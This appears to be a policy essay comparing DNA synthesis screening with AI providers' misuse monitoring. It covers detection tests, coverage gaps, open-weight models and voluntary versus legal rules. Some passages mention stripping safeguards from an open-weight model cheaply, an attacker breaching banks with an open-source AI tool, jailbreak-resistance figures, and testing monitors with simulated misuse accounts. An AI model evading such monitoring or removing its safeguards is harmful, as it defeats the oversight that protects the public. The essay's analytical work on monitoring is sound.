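Monitoring can fail at detection, when somebody checks a harmful order or request and doesn't recognise it. It can also fail at coverage, when nobody checks the order or request. Better software and reviewers improve detection, but coverage depends on how many suppliers or providers check at all.

The evidence is much better for DNA synthesis than for AI, because researchers have tested suppliers and their software and published some of the results.

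### Tests of detection

Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told the US Senate that his team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered DNA encoding fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped it (Esvelt, 2024). In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, he responded by calling for suppliers to screen every order and to ship hazardous sequences only to researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved.

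This is a bad result, but it doesn't show how many suppliers failed to check their orders and how many checked but missed the match. Esvelt says that some of the suppliers did screen, so at least part of the problem was detection. The practices that the team tested also predate the 2024 US framework. *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dates them to October 2023.

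A Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), found that suppliers' screening software could not reliably detect harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team developed patches, but the patched software still missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on the patches, which the team distributed to suppliers worldwide.

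The researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff at the funder Sentinel Bio, reports that a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. It says this margin of safety is unlikely to last as AI design tools improve.

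*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, June 2026) reports a further test of four patched tools. Two robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the shortest length for which the new US policy requires screening, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz nevertheless considers it urgent to develop other approaches to screening.

Software can therefore do well on a problem its makers know about. These tests don't cover the staff who decide how to respond to a flag, and suppliers have less experience judging customers than sequences. Edward You, who represented the FBI in drafting the 2010 US guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the drafters knew more about what people were ordering than about why, and did much less work on intent.

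Another approach is to mark AI-designed proteins when they are generated. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could use a watermark to identify where a design came from, but only if the design tool's developer had chosen to add one.

Real attempts are too rare to show how well screening works, so suppliers have to measure detection with test orders. James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins.

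### Suppliers that do not screen

In 2022 EBRC wrote that nobody knew what share of commercial synthetic DNA went unscreened. The industry consortium estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity.

That figure may overstate the protection, because a malicious buyer can choose a company regardless of its market share. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. If the largest few dozen had 80% of the capacity and all screened, most of the companies a buyer could approach might still not screen.

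Suppliers have understandable reasons not to screen orders. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to its manufacturer. Screening benefits the public, but the supplier pays for it and competes with firms that don't screen.

Most of the cost of screening comes from checking customers, since free software can check sequences. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210. For a new customer placing a $70 order, AI assistance would cut the cost of the check from 20% of the price to less than 2%. Cost is therefore becoming a weaker reason not to screen, although a supplier unconcerned about misuse still gets no obvious benefit from even a cheap check.

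The US policy of November 2026 changes this calculation only for suppliers whose customers receive federal life sciences funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. But requirements on buyers can also affect suppliers in other countries. One German supplier began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

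### Existing machines and separate records

The new US policy doesn't cover benchtop synthesisers already in laboratories. IFP says few are in use, so this gap is probably small, but IFP expects the machines to spread and to make longer sequences. Building in controls now would be much easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. As of November, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on the problem.

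Suppliers also keep separate records, so one may not know that another has refused a customer. According to IFP, work on a clearinghouse for the industry is at an early stage. Reports under the new US policy will let federal authorities see orders across suppliers, but only those that were flagged.

Sentinel Bio is also supporting a shared credential that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once for several DNA suppliers and AI platforms. This would save them time and could reveal suspicious activity across companies. It could also create a central record of what they order and which AI tools they use, the kind of record that critics of storage worry about.

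Even Monrad and colleagues, who have built their strategy on screening, write that it could become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would give it lower priority if necessary.

### Open-weight models and other gaps in AI monitoring

An open-weight model running on the user's own hardware is the closest AI counterpart to a DNA supplier that does not screen. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation, which found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three companies the committees examined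 most closely used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

Such uses are mostly harmless, but the committees also say that the capabilities available to malicious users are growing rapidly. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

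The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used an open-source AI tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. If the attacker ran the model privately, no AI provider could have noticed the misuse.

The committees want American models to replace Chinese ones, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Their recommendations deal with business dependence better than with misuse. Requiring companies to list the models in their products would help an honest firm, but a criminal would ignore the rule. The American open-weight programme they recommend might reduce reliance on China, but its developers couldn't monitor downloaded models any better than Zhipu can monitor its own.

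Zero data retention leaves a much smaller gap in monitoring, because the provider knows who the customer is and still checks each request. A DNA supplier that screened every order but kept no records would have a similar gap.

Like DNA suppliers, AI providers keep separate records. If OpenAI bans someone, that person can try Anthropic, which may not learn of the ban unless OpenAI tells it. The House committees recommend sharing more information about threats. This would help against organised groups that move between providers, but a researcher wrongly banned by one company might then lose access everywhere.

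### Whether strict providers only send people elsewhere

The displacement argument is based on these gaps. If some suppliers screen and others don't, a malicious buyer can still get the DNA from one that doesn't, while those that screen have higher costs and fewer customers.

IFP replies that this argument overlooks deterrence and the chance of getting caught. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars were equipped with it. Similarly, a malicious buyer who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order.

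The size of this effect depends on what happens after a supplier blocks an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers that screen orders catch 90% of the dangerous ones and that the buyer picks suppliers at random. Suppose also that half of the blocked orders lead the police to the buyer, and that the buyer tries again after the other half.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds on the first order | Buyer eventually succeeds |
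|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Success here means only that the buyer receives the DNA, which is far from having a weapon. The example also leaves out people who never try because they fear getting caught.

If police never followed up, a buyer who kept trying would eventually succeed in every row. Unless coverage were complete, a buyer who could identify a supplier that didn't screen would succeed on the first order. Partial coverage therefore offers real protection only if somebody investigates blocked orders and buyers can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which raising coverage from 10% to 20% made little difference but the benefit grew rapidly once coverage passed 50 or 60%.

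This reply is much weaker for AI, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home knows that nobody is monitoring them, whereas a buyer of DNA can be unsure whether a supplier screens.

The displacement of AI misuse to unmonitored models is still far from complete. The espionage and extortion groups in Anthropic's September threat report used Claude although they could have downloaded open-weight models. They may have wanted a more capable model or the convenience of not running their own. Anthropic sees only the people who chose Claude, so it can't tell from its monitoring how many went elsewhere.

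Honest customers can also switch to other models. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the adoption of Chinese models to their low cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance. Stricter monitoring of American models would probably give some firms another reason to switch, and those that handle confidential data are the most likely to do so.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of monitoring can defend it even if many malicious users move to open models. As long as open models lag behind monitored ones, those users must use a weaker model or wait. In the meantime, defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix weaknesses.

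For hacking, the House committees' account suggests a delay of about five months between Mythos Preview and a comparable open model. Selected organisations used at least part of that time to search their software for flaws with Mythos Preview, but a fix protects only those who install it. A bank with a large security team can do a lot in five months, but a small hospital that updates its systems once a year may gain nothing.

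The delay is also temporary. Britain's cyber security agency blames open models for part of the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. The rise suggests that many organisations hadn't finished preparing. But the agency didn't single out Zhipu's model, so the rise doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

Five months helps defenders much less in biology than in hacking. IFP expects vaccines, protective equipment and other defences to take years to develop and distribute, even with help from AI. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine coverage against COVID-19, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. If open models match the frontier in biology as quickly as in hacking, monitoring frontier models will not provide nearly enough time to prepare these defences.

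Misusing biology, unlike hacking, requires physical materials, and DNA suppliers control one of the most important. DNA screening therefore matters more as open models improve, because it can still stop someone who got advice from a model that no provider monitors.

### Independent tests and the case for secrecy

Sentinel Bio has set four targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy genetic material cheaply and easily. A malicious buyer should not be able to tell which providers might let an order through.

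Meeting the two numerical targets would leave sizeable gaps. If 160 of 200 suppliers screened and 144 of those (90%) did it well, the other 56 suppliers would screen poorly or not at all. IFP accepts that some risk would remain and wants controls at other points too, including AI models and contract laboratories.

Measuring progress requires independent tests. The 2024 US framework relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance, and later tests found that some suppliers that claimed to screen did not do it well enough, according to IFP. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* set out a plan to test suppliers through their normal ordering systems in 2024 and 2025. The plan covered the whole process, including how suppliers judge customers and follow up on flags, and EBRC intended to give interested parties an anonymised report.

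EBRC (2025) recommended that outside assessment start with sequence screening, because existing definitions of a sequence of concern were good enough to measure against. Several organisations were preparing to run such assessments, using test data from the standards institute NIST. This is a sensible place to start, but the first official scores may provide little evidence of how well suppliers judge customers.

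Drew Endy of Stanford told Science that NIST, which will run the official tests, has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money, 王 reports. If the tests come late or are too easy, official approval could give suppliers and their customers false confidence.

Sentinel Bio's case for secrecy makes the results of such tests awkward to publish. A public list of suppliers that screen rewards them with business, but IFP warns that malicious buyers could use it to avoid them. Researchers have kept at least three tests of the industry unpublished for that reason and to avoid revealing specific weaknesses. IFP's authors helped with one and reviewed evidence from the other two, and they say the tests confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate. Outsiders can't check this, and the authors work for an organisation that funds efforts to fix the problem.

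The US government has partly decided against secrecy, since it will publish a list of suppliers that meet its conditions. Researchers with federal funding would struggle to follow the rule without one. The list will not identify suppliers that screen badly, and a supplier could be missing from it because it has no federally funded customers. Even so, the list will reduce the uncertainty that Sentinel Bio wants to preserve. Laws that require every supplier in a country to screen would avoid this conflict, because buyers would have to assume that any supplier might screen their orders.

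Where secrecy is necessary, testers can still publish average results, tell each supplier its own score and give the suppliers' names to a regulator. The public would then know whether screening was improving without learning where it was weakest.

### What AI providers publish about detection

A detection rate is the share of real or simulated misuse that a provider's monitoring catches. AI companies publish several figures that sound similar but measure something else.

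| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 96% of summaries accurate enough to judge harm | One step in analysing stored activity |
| Anthropic: safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions | How often safeguards intervene, rightly or wrongly |
| Anthropic: no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of outside testing | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
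| OpenAI: Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards | Refusal by the model |
| OpenAI: more than 200 referrals to police in a quarter | Action taken after detection |

None of these figures would tell a customer or legislator how much misuse goes unnoticed.

A provider can't calculate a detection rate from real misuse because it doesn't know how many cases it missed. It could measure one the way researchers test DNA suppliers, by letting an independent team simulate misuse through ordinary accounts and counting how many of those accounts its monitoring flags. If it flagged 45 of 50, the measured rate would be 90%, and the true rate for that kind of misuse would probably be between 78% and 97%.

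The same method could test whether closer monitoring of stronger models works. The team could run identical simulated misuse on two sets of accounts, one with conversations stored for 30 days and one with zero data retention. If storage raised detection from 60% to 90%, 50 accounts in each set would almost certainly be enough to show a difference. If it raised detection only from 85% to 90%, the team would need nearly 700 in each. Critics could then reasonably ask whether such a small gain justified storing everyone's conversations.

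Such a test would probably measure a higher detection rate than monitoring achieves against the most careful attackers. Testers might imitate misuse they already know about, while a skilled attacker would try something new, and accounts with no history might look suspicious for reasons unrelated to the misuse. The test could still show whether a provider's monitoring was improving.

If a company reported only broad averages, publishing the results would carry less risk than naming DNA suppliers with weak screening. A rate for each capability tier would let outsiders compare the tiers without revealing which requests had escaped notice.

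## Should the duty be voluntary or set by law?

An AI provider may monitor its strongest models more closely because it chooses to, because a customer or funder insists, or because the law requires it. American DNA suppliers operated under voluntary rules for most of two decades before the government attached conditions it could check. Their history offers some evidence on how well each kind of rule adapts and how long it lasts.

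### The best case for each side

The argument for voluntary rules is that a provider sees new kinds of misuse first and can change its own rules as soon as problems appear. Anthropic, for example, announced a replacement for its unpopular storage policy less than three months after introducing it. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and a mistake in a statute can last for years.

An early law on synthetic DNA shows the danger of defining a crime too broadly. Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2004 Congress made it a crime to make or acquire the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers feared that filling an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony. Two years later, a federal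 advisory board recommended repealing the law.

One argument for a law is that it would cover companies that would never volunteer. A careful provider pays for monitoring and may lose customers to a careless one, whereas a law puts the same cost on both. A law would also stay in force after a new chief executive, a takeover or a bad financial year, any of which could end a company's own policy.

Law can limit monitoring as well as require it. When a company sets its own rules, it decides how much of its customers' privacy to give up for safety, and those customers have little say. A legislature could set both a minimum and a maximum storage period, so people who object to storage may not need to oppose legislation.

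### Voluntary DNA screening from 2001 to 2023

Screening began without any government rule. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to check orders, agreed after the 2001 anthrax attacks to test software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. In 2006 it and six other companies formed a consortium to make their screening practices consistent and to lobby for sensible regulation before a disaster led to bad rules. The companies worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

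Commercial pressure nearly weakened the rules in 2009. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper screening system that dropped review by human experts. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November the same two companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept expert review. Peer pressure worked, probably because the industry was small enough for everyone to notice the proposal.

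In December 2006 the federal government's biosecurity advisory board recommended compulsory common standards for DNA suppliers, and federal funding only for researchers who bought from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it was easier to update than a law and did not require a new regulator.

The guidance was hard to update. The health department published it in October 2010 and promised regular reviews. A review that began in 2018 lapsed, restarted in 2020 and produced a new version in October 2023, 13 years after the first. The industry consortium revised its own protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. The companies updated their rules faster, as supporters of voluntary action would expect, but the government's guidance changed about as slowly as legislation and was not legally binding.

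Most large suppliers complied voluntarily. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread, but suggested that a funding condition would strengthen the incentive. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

Coverage looks worse when each company counts equally. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it. Many others work in countries whose governments have never taken up the subject, so they may be unaware that anyone expects them to screen rather than opposed to it.

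### A funding condition that lasted nine days

In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to make screening a condition of federal research funding. The resulting 2024 framework was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, but President Trump had rescinded the order by then. On May 5 he told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also asked for a strategy, due by November 2025, to extend screening to research that receives no federal funding.

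Neither document had appeared by June 2026, when Epstein and colleagues published their history. Researchers told Epstein's team that they no longer knew which rules applied. Some thought the 2023 health department guidance was still in effect, and others believed the 2024 framework had replaced it before disappearing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, had warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" and asked Congress to put the funding requirement into law. The episode supports that argument. Executive policy can be as vulnerable to a change of leadership as a company's policy, and suppliers faced 18 months without a settled rule even though both administrations wanted screening.

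### The reach and penalties of the 2026 policy

The replacement, NSTM-6, arrived on November 5, 2026. It sets duties for suppliers, which NIST will verify, but its penalties fall on the buyer. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the policy ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

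A laboratory manager who saves $50 by using an unlisted supplier could therefore put an entire university's grants at risk. This gives universities a strong reason to block such purchases in their ordering systems, which would enforce the policy without federal inspections of suppliers.

The penalties do not affect buyers who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that such buyers do about 25% of American research on human pathogens. The policy says agencies should encourage screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce this.

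Scientists welcomed the policy with reservations. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected it to make misuse harder, but he found some key wording vague and thought it would greatly increase the workload of biosafety officers at institutions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks too.

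National borders may be less of a problem than Gronvall fears. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want those customers would have to meet American standards, so they think US regulation could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The figure of half assumes rules that cover the whole American market, which NSTM-6 does not provide.

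NSTM-6 may also become outdated quickly. It calls for a review at least every four years, but one day after its release, Monrad and colleagues wrote that technical advances over the previous six months had forced them to change their strategy, and that many current screening protocols might be inadequate without further patches. The next administration can withdraw the policy, as the present one withdrew its predecessor's.

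### Why suppliers asked for regulation

Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a sale, while "providers that skip screening may win the order". For example, if a supplier would make $7 profit on a small order of $70 from a new customer, a $14 human check would turn that into a $7 loss. A competitor that skips the check could keep the $7 or cut its price.

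Hovde and colleagues interviewed suppliers and scientists, and nearly all said the biggest cost of screening came from not knowing what counted as adequate screening. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending more than their competitors. Scientists did not know which orders a company would flag or what documents they would need to get a flagged order approved. A legal standard would resolve much of this uncertainty even if it required no more screening than careful companies already do.

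Suppliers also share a reputation. Industry representatives worry that a near miss involving one company's DNA could damage it. A supplier cannot protect itself from this by screening its own orders well.

Established companies may also welcome rules because new competitors can't afford to comply with them. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously. Hovde and colleagues are unpersuaded, because free screening software exists and the main barrier to entering the bulk market is the cost of manufacturing at scale. They advocate a mandate, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with companies that support one, but their point about free software is easy to check and seems right.

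A detailed legal duty could favour the largest AI companies in a way that DNA screening does not. A small provider can obtain a classifier cheaply, but storing activity securely, analysing it across accounts and employing people to review it cost much more. AI companies also disagree about how monitoring should be designed. A law that required 30 days of storage would adopt Anthropic's original approach and rule out the one OpenAI prefers.

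Support for requiring DNA synthesis screening by law now extends well beyond suppliers. In June 2026 two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised a letter calling on Congress to require screening and recordkeeping. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

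GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats as "genuinely mixed" but predicts that lack of knowledge will become less of a barrier. It recommends that suppliers record orders so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed, and it argues that people who know their orders are traceable will be less likely to misuse them.

Anthropic gives nearly the same reason for storing conversations. In the letter, however, the heads of the AI companies endorsed legal duties, including compulsory record-keeping, only for companies that sell DNA and synthesis machines, and the letter does not address their own industry.

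### Bills in Congress and plans in Europe

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover suppliers regardless of who their customers are. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. The table compares it with NSTM-6 and the European approaches that Mehta and Hopkins describe.

| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 | EU Biotech Act | UK guidance |
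|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Nobody |
| Who checks | NIST | Auditors, with surprise tests | Member states, through audits based on risk | Nobody |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | $500,000 for an individual, $750,000 for an organisation | 5% of annual global revenue | None |
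| Status | Takes full effect in October 2027 | In a Senate committee | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Published in October 2024 |

For a large company, the European penalty would be much higher than the American one. A supplier with $1 billion in revenue would risk a penalty of $50 million under the EU proposal but $750,000 under S. 3741, although an American court could also order the supplier to stop the violation.

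S. 3741 is meant to keep some of the flexibility of voluntary rules. It leaves the details to the Commerce Department, which would have to issue regulations within a year and review them at least every two years. The department could add dangerous sequences to the official list provisionally through a fast procedure. Suppliers could exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and offer quicker reviews to established institutions. They would also send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and could reveal patterns across several companies.

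Unlike NSTM-6, the bill as introduced has no explicit requirement to keep records or to report flagged orders to the police. Auditors would presumably need some records, but the open letter's signatories wanted Congress to require them outright.

A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). It also has support from both parties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in each bill and wants their sponsors to merge them. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, and would apply to sales to foreign customers, whereas S. 3741 covers only sales to people in the United States. The group hopes it will pass early in the next Congress. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

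A bill that relies on voluntary standards has gone further than either. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, is meant to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting standards that industry and researchers help to write. It reached the Senate on July 21, 2026, according to BillTrack50, and would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031. That money could also help the compulsory approach, since NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on funding that nobody has guaranteed.

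Some states have tried to act first. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain certificates and fined those without one up to $1,000 a day. Its sponsors withdrew it after opponents warned of a patchwork of state laws. In 2022, California settled for purchasing rules at its state universities, and a legislator there proposed a wider mandate in February 2026. Gammack supports that proposal but prefers a single federal standard, because a buyer can easily order from another state.

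Britain has no mandate yet, although an economic analysis cited by Hovde and colleagues found that one would produce £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Most of the benefit would come from preventing disasters, so the ratio depends on an estimate of how often they would happen without a mandate.

### What AI laws require on monitoring and incidents

The main AI laws (the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) are much less specific about misuse. They mostly require developers to manage severe risks and report serious incidents. None of them has an equivalent of the rule that a DNA supplier must check every order.

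| Law | Duty that bears on misuse monitoring | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks. The code lists monitoring of prompts and answers among the possible safeguards | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
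| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU combines a voluntary code with a binding law, the AI Act. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Experts and companies can therefore work out the details, as they do under voluntary rules, but a company can't escape the underlying duty by refusing to sign.

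The reporting rules would miss most of the misuse that providers detect. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, would almost certainly fall outside the state's reporting duty. The EU's definition is wider, since a single death can count if an AI system contributed to it, but a regulator would still generally learn of the harm after it happened. NSTM-6 requires reports at a much earlier stage, when a DNA order is flagged.

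None of the three laws requires companies to increase misuse monitoring when a model reaches a higher capability tier. California and New York add duties for developers above a certain size. Each company still defines its own tiers and decides how much monitoring each one requires.

California gives those decisions some legal weight. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised 30 days of stored activity for every model in the top tier, the state could enforce that promise. But the penalty may also lead to vaguer promises, because it gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the number and write "appropriate monitoring" instead.

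### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government made its most forceful intervention over the misuse of an AI model without relying on any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

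The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had agreed to detect risks from the models, cooperate with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. In June the White House also introduced a voluntary framework under which developers share new models with the government before release.

Regulation by negotiation seems a fair description of what happened. The government used its power to control who may receive exported technology, and the dispute ended with commitments from Anthropic about how it monitors its users. Anthropic accepted them while two of its most important products were off the market, so the agreement was voluntary only in a narrow sense. The company also has a strong reason to keep it, because the government could issue another order.

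The method produced commitments on detection and reporting in less than three weeks, whereas the replacement for the DNA framework arrived 15 months late. It also let officials concentrate on the models that worried them, without having to write a definition that would fit every future model.

The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic's agreement bound only Anthropic. OpenAI took on no matching duty, however capable its next model might be. Other developers could only guess what would trigger a similar order, and customers could not comment on a promise that might affect their privacy. Public comment can improve a rule. When the health department consulted on its first DNA guidance, critics objected to a proposal to screen only orders of at least 200 base pairs, and the final version recommended screening all orders of double-stranded DNA.

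It is also unclear how much difference the agreement made. Anthropic already had its 30-day storage rule and wider classifiers in place when the models launched, before the government acted. It also already shared some intelligence with authorities when it thought this appropriate. The most important difference may be that the government now expects Anthropic to report malicious activity.

### How long company promises last

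Four months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a more demanding promise to pause unilaterally if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The promise was part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace of development.

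That reasoning may well be sound, and a company should be able to correct flaws in its policy. But outsiders cannot rely on a promise that the company is free to change, and people who trusted the old policy had no vote on the new one. The company also dropped the commitment because of competition, and a rule binding everyone would relieve that pressure.

California's law would not have prevented the change. It lets a large developer modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement makes a retreat visible, which is useful, but the state can enforce only the current framework.

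The DNA suppliers' commitment has lasted much longer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders since 2009, and their protocol has become stricter. Screening costs them a modest share of revenue, and their main competitors made the same promise. An AI company that paused unilaterally could lose its market position, and no competitor had to join the pause.

Closer monitoring falls between the two. It costs far less than a pause, so a company can probably sustain it for longer. But Anthropic relaxed its storage rule for large customers within months. Voluntary monitoring is likely to last longest where customers barely notice it, as with automatic checks on single requests. Storage and human review are harder to sustain, because a competitor can advertise that it does neither.

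Laws change too. New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect to bring it closer to California's law. But a legislature has to make such changes in public, and they apply to every company at once.

### Purchasing conditions, certificates and audits

Governments can make voluntary rules harder to ignore without imposing a duty on the whole industry. NSTM-6 does this by attaching conditions to purchases. This works because federal money pays for most American research on human pathogens, so few suppliers to that market can afford to refuse.

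A similar condition for AI might require federal agencies and their contractors to use only providers whose misuse monitoring met a standard. The government presumably makes up a much smaller share of the market for AI than for DNA used in pathogen research, so providers would have less incentive to comply. A provider could also apply the required monitoring only to government accounts. Most misuse probably happens on other accounts, so the condition would have to cover those too to achieve much.

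Mehta and Hopkins want NIST to support a quality mark for DNA suppliers that pass its tests, which would give careful suppliers something to advertise. They also hope to expand the mostly American industry of independent screening services, so that small suppliers can buy the screening they need to comply instead of building their own. They compare this with pharmaceutical testing, where strict American standards created early demand for testing companies that later sold their services abroad.

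Mehta and Hopkins say a mandate should come only after somebody can measure whether screening works. Without reliable tests, a mandate can produce little more than paperwork. NIST has spent several years developing ways to measure DNA screening, and Mehta and Hopkins think these are now good enough to support wider requirements. Measurements of AI monitoring are not yet that good, so a certificate issued today would mostly confirm that a company had written policies and employed reviewers.

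Audits could begin sooner, because an auditor can check whether a company does what it says before anyone agrees on what it should do. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic deletes stored conversations after 30 days or that OpenAI's staff cannot read the content behind an alert. Surprise tests of the kind S. 3741 proposes for DNA suppliers would go further by checking whether the monitoring catches simulated misuse. Gammack dismisses a rule without audits or consequences as "a voluntary guideline", and much of current AI law on misuse monitoring fits that description fairly well.

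A modest law could build on audits without choosing between Anthropic's design and OpenAI's. It could require large providers to state how they monitor models at each capability tier, let independent testers check that monitoring, and give notice before weakening it. Companies would still decide how to look for misuse and could change their methods as quickly as they do now.

Such a law would not stop a company from setting the threshold for its top tier so high that no model ever reached it. A regulator would need the power to challenge the tiers, much as the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Otherwise, compliance would be easiest for the provider with the least demanding policy.
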